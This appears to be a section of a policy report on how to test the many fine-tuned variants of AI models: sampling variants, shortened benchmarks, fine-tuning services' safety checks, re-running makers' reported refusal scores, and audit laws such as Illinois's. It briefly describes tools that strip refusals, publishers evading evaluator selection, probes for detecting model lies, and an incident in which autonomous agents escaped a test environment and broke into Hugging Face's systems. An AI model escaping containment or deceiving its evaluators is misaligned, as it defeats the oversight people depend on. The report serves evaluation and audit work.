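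No published survey seems to have tested refusals in a random sample of all the variants of a major model family. Such a survey wouldn't be expensive. If a short refusal test cost $25 in computing per variant, as a shortened static benchmark might, testing 300 variants would cost $7,500, plus staff time.

### The EU Code's choice of versions

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* selects versions by risk and use. Its glossary generally defines a "model" as all the versions that together create the model's systemic risk. These include at least the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

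Suppose a developer has 50 versions and this rule selects five: the most advanced, its counterpart without safeguards and three widely used ones. A random sample of five would include the most advanced version only 10% of the time, and both it and its counterpart less than 1% of the time. The Code's rule is therefore much better for finding the greatest capability.

The rule is worse at finding faults in unremarkable versions. Suppose ten of the 45 versions it doesn't select share a fault that none of the selected five has. Testing those five would never find it, but testing a random sample of five from all 50 would find it 69% of the time. Also testing five of the other 45 at random would raise the rule's chance from zero to 73%. The Code doesn't require such a sample, but an outside evaluator could add one.

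After release, outside evaluators normally get free access to fewer versions. These include the most capable one on the market and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards, but not necessarily other widely used ones. The glossary also doesn't make clear whether someone else's fine-tune counts as a version of the developer's model. The rule probably covers versions the developer makes or offers, since the duties fall on the developer. An evaluator could still apply the same idea to a public model family by testing its most capable variants, those without safeguards and the most popular ones.

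### Variants that samples miss

A sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from. Variants on private servers aren't on any public list, so a random sample from Hugging Face can't put an upper limit on how many private variants are faulty. Companies that sell fine-tuning could partly solve this by drawing random samples of their customers' models for outsiders to test, if the customers agreed.

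Evaluators also need to account for withdrawn variants, because people may still have copies. The account Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies of models without safeguards, 11% of the total in the 10a Labs survey, but its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey. If 30 of an evaluator's 300 chosen variants disappeared before testing and the other 270 passed, reporting only the 270 passes could be misleading. The site might have removed the 30 because they were faulty, in which case 10% of the original sample would have failed. Evaluators could largely prevent this problem by downloading every selected variant on the day they draw the sample.

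The population of variants also changes quickly, so a sample can be out of date within a month. Heretic, a tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command, came out in late 2025. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025, but in November it accounted for 55.5% of new original models without safeguards.

Publishers may also change their behaviour if they know how evaluators choose variants. They can avoid a keyword search by leaving out the word "uncensored", and stay under a download threshold by uploading the same model under several names. Random selection is harder to avoid, particularly if the evaluator announces the method but keeps the choices secret until the draw. A publisher could still upload many copies of a sound variant, which would lower the measured fault rate without fixing any faulty ones, so evaluators should remove duplicate weights before drawing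 the sample.

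## Getting a result from fewer test questions

Once evaluators have chosen a variant, they can often measure its general ability with a small fraction of a benchmark's questions. The safest way to use fewer questions is to give the variant and its parent the same ones. Statistical methods based on other models' answers can reduce the number further, but they work best on models that resemble those already tested. These methods are poor at finding new faults or rare harmful behaviour.

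### Giving parent and variant the same questions

Suppose a parent gets 70% of 1,000 questions right and its variant gets 68% of the same questions right. On 80 questions (8%), exactly one of the two models is right: the parent on 50 and the variant on 30. If d is that 8%, D is the difference between the scores and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is:

√((d − D²) / n) = √((0.08 − 0.02²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

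If each model had instead answered its own random sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be:

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 1,000) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

If both models answer the same questions, the 95% confidence interval for the variant's loss is 0.25 to 3.75 points, so the variant is probably worse. If each model answers a separate sample of questions, the interval runs from a 2-point gain to a 6-point loss. To get the same precision with separate samples, evaluators would need about 5,400 questions per model, over five times as many.

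A disagreement of 8% is realistic for a variant and its parent. The public fine-tunes that Usama and Qadir examined answered 6% to 14% of questions differently from their parents, and in some of those cases both answers were wrong. Pairing also helps with less similar models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it wherever practical, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions.

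Small changes still take a lot of questions to detect. When two models disagree on 8% of questions, an evaluator needs about 1,600 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss, and about 6,300 for a 1-point loss. Borderline results can also depend on the formula. For one close pair of models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the usual approximation gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact calculation gave 0.054, so only the first was significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold.

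*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures how much disagreement is noise by comparing two samples from the same model, which can differ only by chance. It also sets in advance how small a change must be to count as no change. Answers to different wordings of the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the analysis should treat them as one group.

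The evaluator has to run the parent model only once and can then compare its stored answers with those of any number of variants, as long as the prompts and settings stay the same.

### How item response theory shortens a test

Item response theory (IRT) comes from the design of school and university exams. It separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions, so that two people who took different questions can still get comparable scores. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer is:

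P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 2% chance at difficulty 5. Researchers first estimate the difficulties from models that have answered the whole benchmark. They can then estimate a new model's ability from its answers to a few questions.

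A question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. If p is the chance of a right answer, the information is p(1 − p), so a question the model has a 2% chance of getting right provides about a thirteenth as much. An adaptive test therefore keeps choosing questions whose difficulty is close to its current estimate of the model's ability. More elaborate versions of IRT also measure how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that questions that do this well are more informative, especially when their difficulty matches the model's ability.

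Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used IRT to build fixed short tests. They grouped questions that had similar difficulty and needed similar abilities, then chose the most typical question from each group. To predict the full score, they combined the model's real answers with predictions for the questions it hadn't seen:

predicted score = (right answers + sum of predicted probabilities) / all questions

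Suppose a model gets 72 of 100 questions right and the method predicts it would get 69% of the other 13,900 right. Its predicted score on all 14,000 is then 69.0%, though it answered fewer than 1% of them. To guard against bad predictions, the final version of the method combines this score with a weighted average of the model's results on the 100 questions it answered.

The researchers used results from 395 models, fitting the method on three-quarters of them and testing it on the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, 100 chosen questions predicted the full score to within about 2 points on average, and the error almost never exceeded 4 points. A plain random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average for a model that scores 70%. The chosen questions are clearly better than a random sample, but their typical error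 is still as large as the drop in the paired example.

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) made it easier to add new questions. Estimating a question's difficulty normally requires answers from many models, but they trained a simple predictor to estimate it from the question's text. They used 183 models and 78,712 questions from 22 datasets, and the predicted difficulties worked about as well as those estimated from models' answers.

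In their simulations, adaptive testing reached 95% reliability with 50% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 82% fewer. At that reliability, nearly all the variation in estimated ability reflects real differences between test-takers. This figure isn't comparable with the 2 points for *tinyBenchmarks*, which measure error in percentage points. The 200 test-takers were simulated and presumably behaved as the theory assumes, which a fine-tuned variant may not do.

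Truong and colleagues also used IRT to compare versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The June 2023 version scored 0.99 and the November version 0.02. This means that the chance of a safe answer to a question of difficulty 0 fell from 73% to about 50%.

### Models unlike those already tested

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared eleven ways of shortening a test, using 19 benchmarks. They first fitted the methods to a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. They then made the task harder by fitting the methods to the weakest half and predicting the scores of the strongest 30%.

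The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods. The regression uses results from earlier models to estimate how answers to the sampled questions relate to the full score. The corrected prediction method predicts the answers to all the questions, then adjusts the total using the prediction errors on the questions the model did answer.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
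|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random questions with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected prediction | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression worked very well on similar models but badly on stronger ones, where its error was 11 points even with 200 questions. Zhang and colleagues also say that a plain average over twice as many questions beats every other method. Their average results don't quite support this. On similar models, a plain average over 100 random questions had an error of 3.3 points, while regression had an error of 2.9 with 50. But the gap is small, and asking more questions is much simpler.

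An ordinary fine-tuned variant probably counts as a similar model if the method has already learned from related models, but a variant with an unexpected new skill doesn't. These methods are therefore likely to do worst on some of the variants that evaluators most want to find.

The corrected prediction suggests a safer shortcut, which is to use the parent's answers as the guesses:

variant's full score ≈ parent's full score + (variant's sample score − parent's sample score)

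Suppose the parent has answered all 10,000 questions in a benchmark and the variant answers a random 1,000. With the scores and disagreement from the earlier example, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.85 points, compared with 1.4 using the variant's answers alone. Because the sample is random, the estimate is right on average even if the variant behaves nothing like its parent, though it is then less precise.

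### Predicting scores from relatives

Predicting a variant's score from its family would take even less testing. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* with 143 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, keeping 18 for the final test. Their simplest method averages the results of a model's close relatives, such as its parents. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.61 on a test of multi-step reasoning and 0.47 on a test of broad knowledge, but only 0.18 on following instructions. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning changes refusals more than it changes knowledge.

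A second method, which combined family links with the models' answers to 1,000 sample questions, raised the correlation across all the benchmarks from 0.37 to 0.72. With only 18 test models, the true correlation could be from about 0.38 to 0.89. The correlation measures how well the method orders the variants, so individual predictions could still be many points off.

Newer work predicts scores without relying on links between models in the same family. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though over three-quarters of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. They found that two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation on benchmarks the models shared. Scores on five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. The median error was 4.8 points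 when they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using five of each model's own scores and other models' results from before its release.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos left out near-duplicate versions of the same model because one version's scores would have nearly determined the other's. Scores for close variants should therefore be easier to predict than scores for the models they studied, but they didn't test this. Two numbers also can't describe a variant that is normal in every way except one.

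*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict a model's score from stored answers. The method compares two models' answers to similar questions, so it works even if the models have no questions in common. It then estimates a model's score from the scores of models that answer similarly. On one collection of 16 tasks, the method had an average error of 6.0 points with eight questions per task, compared with 8.1 from the eight answers alone. On another collection, its error was 10.9 points, compared with 9.2 from the answers alone, but combining methods reduced the error to 7.3.

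Predictions with errors of 4 to 7 points can help evaluators decide which variants to test first, but they are too imprecise to show that a variant is as good as its parent. Evaluators could also use the predictions to spot variants whose real scores are far from the predicted ones, which may mean something unusual happened in training.

### Faults that a short test can miss

Suppose fine-tuning ruins a variant's knowledge of one of MMLU's 57 subjects, and its score there falls from 70% to 25%, the level of guessing. If all the subjects are the same size, the overall score falls by only 0.8 points, so even a perfect prediction of the overall score would barely show the damage. A random set of 100 questions would include about two from that subject on average, and would have a 17% chance of including none.

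Choosing the most informative questions can make this problem worse. Truong and colleagues removed questions that every model had answered the same way, since these don't help to estimate ability. But if every ordinary model refuses a harmful request, that request would clearly distinguish a variant that complies. Adaptive tests have a similar weakness. For a model with an ability of 3, a question of difficulty −3 provides about a hundredth as much information as one of difficulty 3, so the test would hardly ever include it.

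Maia Polo and colleagues came closest to testing variants when they tried their method on 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology and finance. Their predictions became noticeably worse when they chose questions only by which earlier models had got them right, but only slightly worse when they used IRT. The IRT result is encouraging for estimating a specialised variant's overall MMLU score, but it doesn't show that the short test would reveal a particular fault. The researchers expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions and pass hard ones, as some damaged variants might.

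No published study seems to have deliberately given variants narrow faults and counted how many a short test caught. Until one does, evaluators could add questions from the field the variant's maker trained it for. They could also add a random sample of easy questions and harmful requests that the parent handled correctly. If the sample had 300 items and the variant handled them all correctly too, its failure rate on items of that kind would probably be below 1%.

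### Tests that are hard to shorten

Static benchmarks are the easiest to shorten, by a factor of 100 to 200 if the aim is only to rank models. For agent tasks, the best reduction in Hugging Face's survey of evaluation costs was a factor of 2 to 3.5. No general method saves much when the test involves training a model.

Static benchmarks have thousands of quick questions that overlap in what they measure. An agent task can take many steps and still produce only one result, and the same agent may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating tasks to account for this variation can cancel the saving from using fewer of them. If an evaluator shortens a benchmark by a factor of 3.5 and runs it eight times, that takes about 2.3 times as many task attempts as running the full benchmark once.

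Pairing can help less with agents too. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of passing any given task, purely by luck. On about half of the tasks, one model will pass and the other will fail, and pairing won't reduce the number of tasks needed.

The method that produced the figure of 2 to 3.5 keeps only tasks that earlier models passed 30% to 70% of the time. This works for ranking models, but it discards the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous capability might first appear. An evaluator worried about hacking would want to keep some tasks that no earlier model had passed.

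Tests that involve training are even harder to shorten. Researchers evaluating one model design on The Well, a collection of scientific datasets, train it 80 times for 12 hours each. MLE-Bench, which tests whether agents can do machine-learning work, allows 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 competitions. Evaluators could use fewer datasets or shorter time limits, but the test would then measure something narrower.

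### Ranking models and measuring rare behaviour

These reductions preserve the ranking of the models, which is often easy because many models' scores are far apart. If one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another answers 50%, a test of 100 questions will nearly always rank them correctly. A short test is much worse at measuring how often a model does something rare, which safety evaluators often need to do.

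Suppose a parent model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of requests and its variant to 1%. The variant would have a 37% chance of giving no harmful answers to 100 requests. The evaluator would need about 4,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pairing hardly reduces this number if the failures are random, because the two models will seldom fail on the same request.

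Evaluators can find more failures by choosing requests that are likely to cause them, but they then have to weight the results as they would for a stratified sample of variants. The judge also has to be very accurate, because one that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would produce about as many false alarms as the variant produced real failures.

### Sharing answers to individual questions

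Most of these methods need other models' answers to individual questions, which evaluators often don't publish. One possible source is the public repository for Every Eval Ever, the EvalEval Coalition's common format for evaluation logs. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Eval Ever* that by May 2026 the repository held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Each record can state who ran the test and with what settings, and an optional file holds the prompts, answers and scores for individual questions. Rerunning all these evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, by a conservative estimate that excludes agent tests and repeated runs.

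An evaluator who finds the parent's answers there only has to run the variant, which halves the work of a first comparison. The answers can also provide the difficulty estimates for IRT. But the question-level data is much sparser than a reader would expect from the headline numbers. Helm and colleagues found that it covered 165 models and 36 benchmarks, with results for only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It can therefore include at most a tiny share of published variants.

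Many records also lack the details needed to compare results. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of results didn't identify the service or software that ran the model. This can matter a lot, since the same Llama model once scored 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU with different testing software.

Stored answers can differ from new ones even when nobody has changed the model. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with the official records. On one benchmark of factual knowledge, only about 92% of the scores matched, probably because the models choose their words partly at random. The other 8% equals the disagreement in the paired example, although no variant was involved here. On another benchmark, the official records for one model contained empty answers, all scored as zero.

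Before relying on a parent model's stored answers, an evaluator should rerun the parent on a few hundred of the same questions and check that the results match. The evaluator should also keep some questions private, because anyone who makes a variant could train it on the public ones.

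## Who tests what, and what is left for outside evaluators

Shorter tests make each variant quicker to examine, but outside evaluators can still examine only a tiny share of them. Other people and companies already handle every variant. Someone trains it, a fine-tuning service or hosting platform may store it, and a deployer may build it into a product. If they ran the routine tests, outside evaluators could concentrate on checking whether the tests were run honestly and whether they worked.

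### What each party can see and test

| Party | What it can see | What it can test automatically | What it gains by passing a bad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Its training data, unreleased versions and past results, but not what people do with downloaded weights | Its own versions, including deliberately dangerous fine-tunes | An earlier release and more customers |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer's training data, the finished model and often its use | The data before training and the model afterwards | Fees for training and use |
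| Hosting platform | Public weights, descriptions and download counts | Any public variant | More models and visitors |
| Maker of the variant | Its own data and training method | The variant and its parent, side by side | Downloads or sales, and no retraining costs |
| Deployer | Users' requests and complaints | The tasks its product performs | An earlier launch and lower costs |
| Outside evaluator | Public information and whatever others share | A small selection of variants | Repeat business, if the tested company pays |

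The base model's developer is well placed to run worst-case fine-tuning tests because it has the expertise and the computing power. The maker of a variant knows the training data and can look for accidental triggers that an outsider would have to guess. A deployer knows which mistakes matter in its product and has a reason to test for them, since it loses customers if the product gives bad answers. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, such as the owner of a network that a user attacks with the deployer's model.

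Refusal tests suit fine-tuning services because a service can run the same test on every model before the customer gets access. Some already do.

### Automatic checks by fine-tuning services

Like OpenAI, Microsoft checks the models its customers fine-tune. It sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if the content is too severe. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks the model if it gives harmful answers in the same categories too often. Customers can't change the thresholds.

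Neither company's guide gives the pass marks, and neither company's check measures capabilities such as hacking. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict, "deployable or not deployable". This protects customers' data, but an auditor can't tell whether a model passed easily or barely.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes how Amazon's cloud business uses classifiers to look for harmful content in what users send and what models answer. AWS may run these classifiers on fine-tuned models too. It doesn't store the text, and no person reviews it. AWS may share anonymous totals with the company that supplied the base model, which could alert that company to a problem among its variants without revealing which one is responsible. Customers may have to pay for a fine-tuning job that fails AWS's automated tests, whereas Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its checks.

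Whether a model passes also depends on when it is checked. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed, although an earlier one trained on the same dataset with the same settings and random seed had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. One complaint is weak evidence, but a service should record which version of its check a model passed.

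Deliberate attacks are harder to catch. The automated auditor in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones.

Customers can also move between services. Microsoft said in a post about its own service that it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April 2026. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on January 14, 2027, while Microsoft lists March 31 as the retirement date for a version of the same model. Two variants of GPT-4o may therefore have passed quite different checks.

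OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, but it scheduled its evaluation tool to close on November 30, 2026, and now directs them to another program, Promptfoo.

### What hosting platforms display

A hosting platform can check variants that no fine-tuning service has, because it holds their weights. Hugging Face displays model cards, but Chae and colleagues note that the sections on bias, risks and limitations in its standard template are optional. Of the 500 popular models they examined, 425 had a stated licence but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Safety coverage in the cards varied by developer. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention it, so someone who downloads a Qwen model may never see the policy.

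A platform could run a short refusal test itself and show the result beside the model. To save money, it could wait until a model had 200 downloads. Based on Hugging Face's August figures, about 14% of models reach that threshold, or roughly 360 of the 2,500 added each day. At $25 of computing per test, testing them would cost $9,000 a day, or $3.3 million a year. The actual cost would be lower because many uploads, such as image models and search tools, don't answer requests.

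This would be the most useful addition to the present checks. It wouldn't cover private variants, and a platform that displayed bad results might lose uploads to one that didn't, so platforms may not do it unless large customers press them to or the law requires it.

### Joint testing of parent and variant

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose that the developer of a base model and whoever modifies it share the testing. The developer would test the base model with standard benchmarks. The modifier would repeat those tests on the modified model, add tests for its intended use and examine any differences.

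The comparison would also help determine who is responsible for a fault. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot to decide who is eligible for car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates against some customers. If the original model discriminates in the same way, its provider is ultimately responsible. If only the fine-tuned version discriminates, the company is responsible. If fine-tuning made an existing fault worse, both may be liable.

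To make such comparisons possible, Hacker and Holweg want a voluntary repository of unmodified base models and a voluntary register of altered ones. If a provider hadn't deposited its original model, a court would presume the provider was at fault unless it showed otherwise, for instance by letting a neutral third party examine the model in confidence. They acknowledge this presumption would probably need new legislation.

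A repository would also help customers compare an old variant with its parent after the parent is shut down. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, for example, customers will be unable to test it unless another service still runs it.

Substantial changes would require a proportionate risk assessment before release, while minor ones would need only documentation and an internal review of possible consequences. Unlike the EU's present threshold, the test for "substantial" would depend on risk as well as computing, so a fine-tune that used little computing but removed safeguards could qualify. Small companies could use templates and simpler reviews but would remain liable for harm.

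The weak point is the rule for assigning blame, because a base model may refuse dangerous questions that its fine-tuned version answers well, as gpt-oss did in one of OpenAI's biology tests. The fine-tuner would then get all the blame in a joint test, even though much of the knowledge presumably came from the base model. The developer should therefore test a version of the base model without refusals as well. Voluntary registers will also attract careful companies more than the anonymous accounts that publish uncensored models.

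### Re-running a random share

If makers, services and platforms do most of the testing, an outside evaluator can check a random sample of their results. For example, if the makers of 10,000 variants each report how many of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests their variant fulfils, the evaluator can download some of the variants at random and repeat the test.

Even honest results won't match exactly, given the variation between runs that Fraser and colleagues found. If a maker honestly reports 20%, the standard error of the difference between the two runs is at most:

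√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 440) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

The evaluator could flag a report only when the new score is at least 6.3 points higher than the reported one, which would wrongly flag about 1% of honest reports. If the maker reported 20% but the true rate is 30%, a re-run has about a 96% chance of leading to a flag. If the true rate is 25%, the chance is only about 27%.

Let f be the share of reports that are false and c the chance that a re-run exposes a false one. As in the search for a rare fault, the number of re-runs needed for a 95% chance of exposing at least one is:

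n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f × c)

| False reports | Re-runs needed if makers hide 10 points | Re-runs needed if makers hide 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | About 110 |
| 5% | 62 | About 220 |
| 1% | 312 | About 1,110 |

These numbers hardly depend on the total number of reports, so the method suits a growing population of variants. At $25 of computing each, 220 re-runs would cost $5,500, while repeating all 10,000 tests would cost $250,000. About two honest reports in that sample would also fail, so the evaluator should retest every flagged variant with more requests before accusing anyone.

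Small exaggerations are easier to find if they are common. If every maker understated its rate by 3 points, few individual reports would look suspicious, but evaluators could detect the pattern from the average difference across 62 re-runs, which would have a standard error of only about 0.3 points.

Detecting that some reports are false is much easier than deterring any particular maker. With 62 re-runs among 10,000 reports, a maker who hides 10 points has about a 0.6% chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be about 170 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. A company with many products on a platform might fear removal that much, but someone with an anonymous account could open another. Evaluators could raise the chance of catching false reports about popular variants by checking those variants more often, as long as every report still had some chance of selection.

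The evaluator must test the exact weights that the maker tested. Retraining the variant from its published recipe isn't a fair check, because a different random seed can change the refusal score by several points.

### Auditing the procedure and investigating incidents

A re-run can reproduce a score even if the test is bad. An evaluator should therefore also examine the procedure, including the questions, the settings and the judge. For example, if the judge mistakes single-letter answers for harmful ones, every re-run that uses the same judge will repeat the mistake.

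The evaluator could test a fine-tuning service by submitting jobs with known faults and counting how many get through. This would work even at Microsoft, where the only record of a past decision is the verdict. The service would have to agree in advance, or it might treat the evaluator as an attacker and close the account.

Investigating incidents takes more access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

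An incident involving a variant could be harder to investigate, because the maker might have deleted or replaced the weights by then. Services and deployers should keep a copy of each version they put into use, along with its data and test results.

### What access, data and computing buy

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much an auditor gains from more access to a model, more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audits, and ran each combination of resources 64 times. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's output. At higher levels it also received the model's numerical scores, and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

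The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. This gap can range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for the audit and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

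In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, access to the numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

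The third audit tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The table gives average results on the same scale.

| Access | Example conversations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Access to each further layer added at most 0.01. But the probes had learned to recognise one kind of lie, in which the system prompt told the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on these lies to 0.67 on other kinds, where more data often made it worse. An auditor who relied on the first figure would be far too confident in the detector.

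The first two audits used very simple models with five inputs, and they measured "computing" by the size of the probe, not by the computation needed to run the audited model. Their results therefore can't be used to set an audit budget, but they do show that the right access depends on the task. An evaluator of open-weight variants already has every layer and mainly lacks money and staff. For a variant inside a company's service, the second audit suggests that extra queries can't replace access when the company might be substituting answers.

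### Who controls the tests

An evaluator can have good access and still not be independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, propose a framework with four parts:

- Power is control over the design of the tests and over the computing, data, money and model access they need.
- Access concerns the terms on which others provide those resources, including time limits and restrictions on publishing.
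- Adequacy concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and fits the place where people will use the model.
- Independence is the ability to choose what to test, run it, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

They applied it to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. The institutes that led the joint exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

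The sample is small and comes from published documents, so it can't show how common these arrangements are. Still, the framework shows a risk in having outside evaluators only re-run tests that developers designed, since they would have resources but no control over the questions. Outside evaluators should keep part of their budget for tests and variants they choose themselves, and for computing that no tested company can withdraw.

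### Audit proposals and the Illinois law

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, covering security, decision-making and internal use of AI as well as released models. It defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

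Each audit finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would expire automatically when they changed. This would suit variants well, since a finding would expire when the weights changed unless the auditor had planned for the change. But the proposal concerns frontier companies, so it would affect a hobbyist's variant only indirectly, through the safeguards of the company that made the base model.

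Illinois's AI safety law is similar to those of California and New York, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, which is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor mainly reviews the company's practices and doesn't have to test every model.

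The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

The audit does not appear to cover variants made by other people, unless their maker is also a large frontier developer. When a developer covered by the law releases a "substantially modified" frontier model of its own, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. It is less clear whether the audit covers models that customers fine-tune through a large developer's service. An auditor could reasonably examine the service's automatic checks as part of the developer's safeguards, but that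 is different from auditing each customer's model.

### Cost, conflicts of interest and false assurance

The most obvious objection to spreading the work around is cost. A student who uploads an adapter can't pay for an evaluation, and burdensome testing requirements might push small makers onto sites with no rules. But the cheapest tests cost a few dollars, and a service or platform can run them without involving the maker. Developers of base models and companies that put variants to risky uses should be responsible for the expensive tests.

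Auditors may also be scarce. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law depends on a profession that doesn't exist. The start date gives people some time to build one, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme to accredit auditors. But if demand grows faster than expertise, developers will be able to choose among inexperienced firms and may hire the most lenient.

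That problem is worse if the company under audit also pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the law's tests of independence include a bar on financial ties, but the developer still hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that could sell or conduct such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. That is a reason to take their warnings about payment seriously and to treat their case for more auditing with some caution. For variants, a platform could charge commercial uploaders a small fee and assign evaluators at random, so that no maker could choose its own.

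The most serious objection is false assurance. A green tick beside a model could persuade people to trust it with tasks that nobody tested, and a company could advertise a passed audit as proof that its models are safe. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. A platform can reduce this risk by replacing the tick with a short statement, such as "Refused 412 of 440 harmful requests on December 1; hacking ability not tested", along with a fingerprint of the exact weights and an expiry date.
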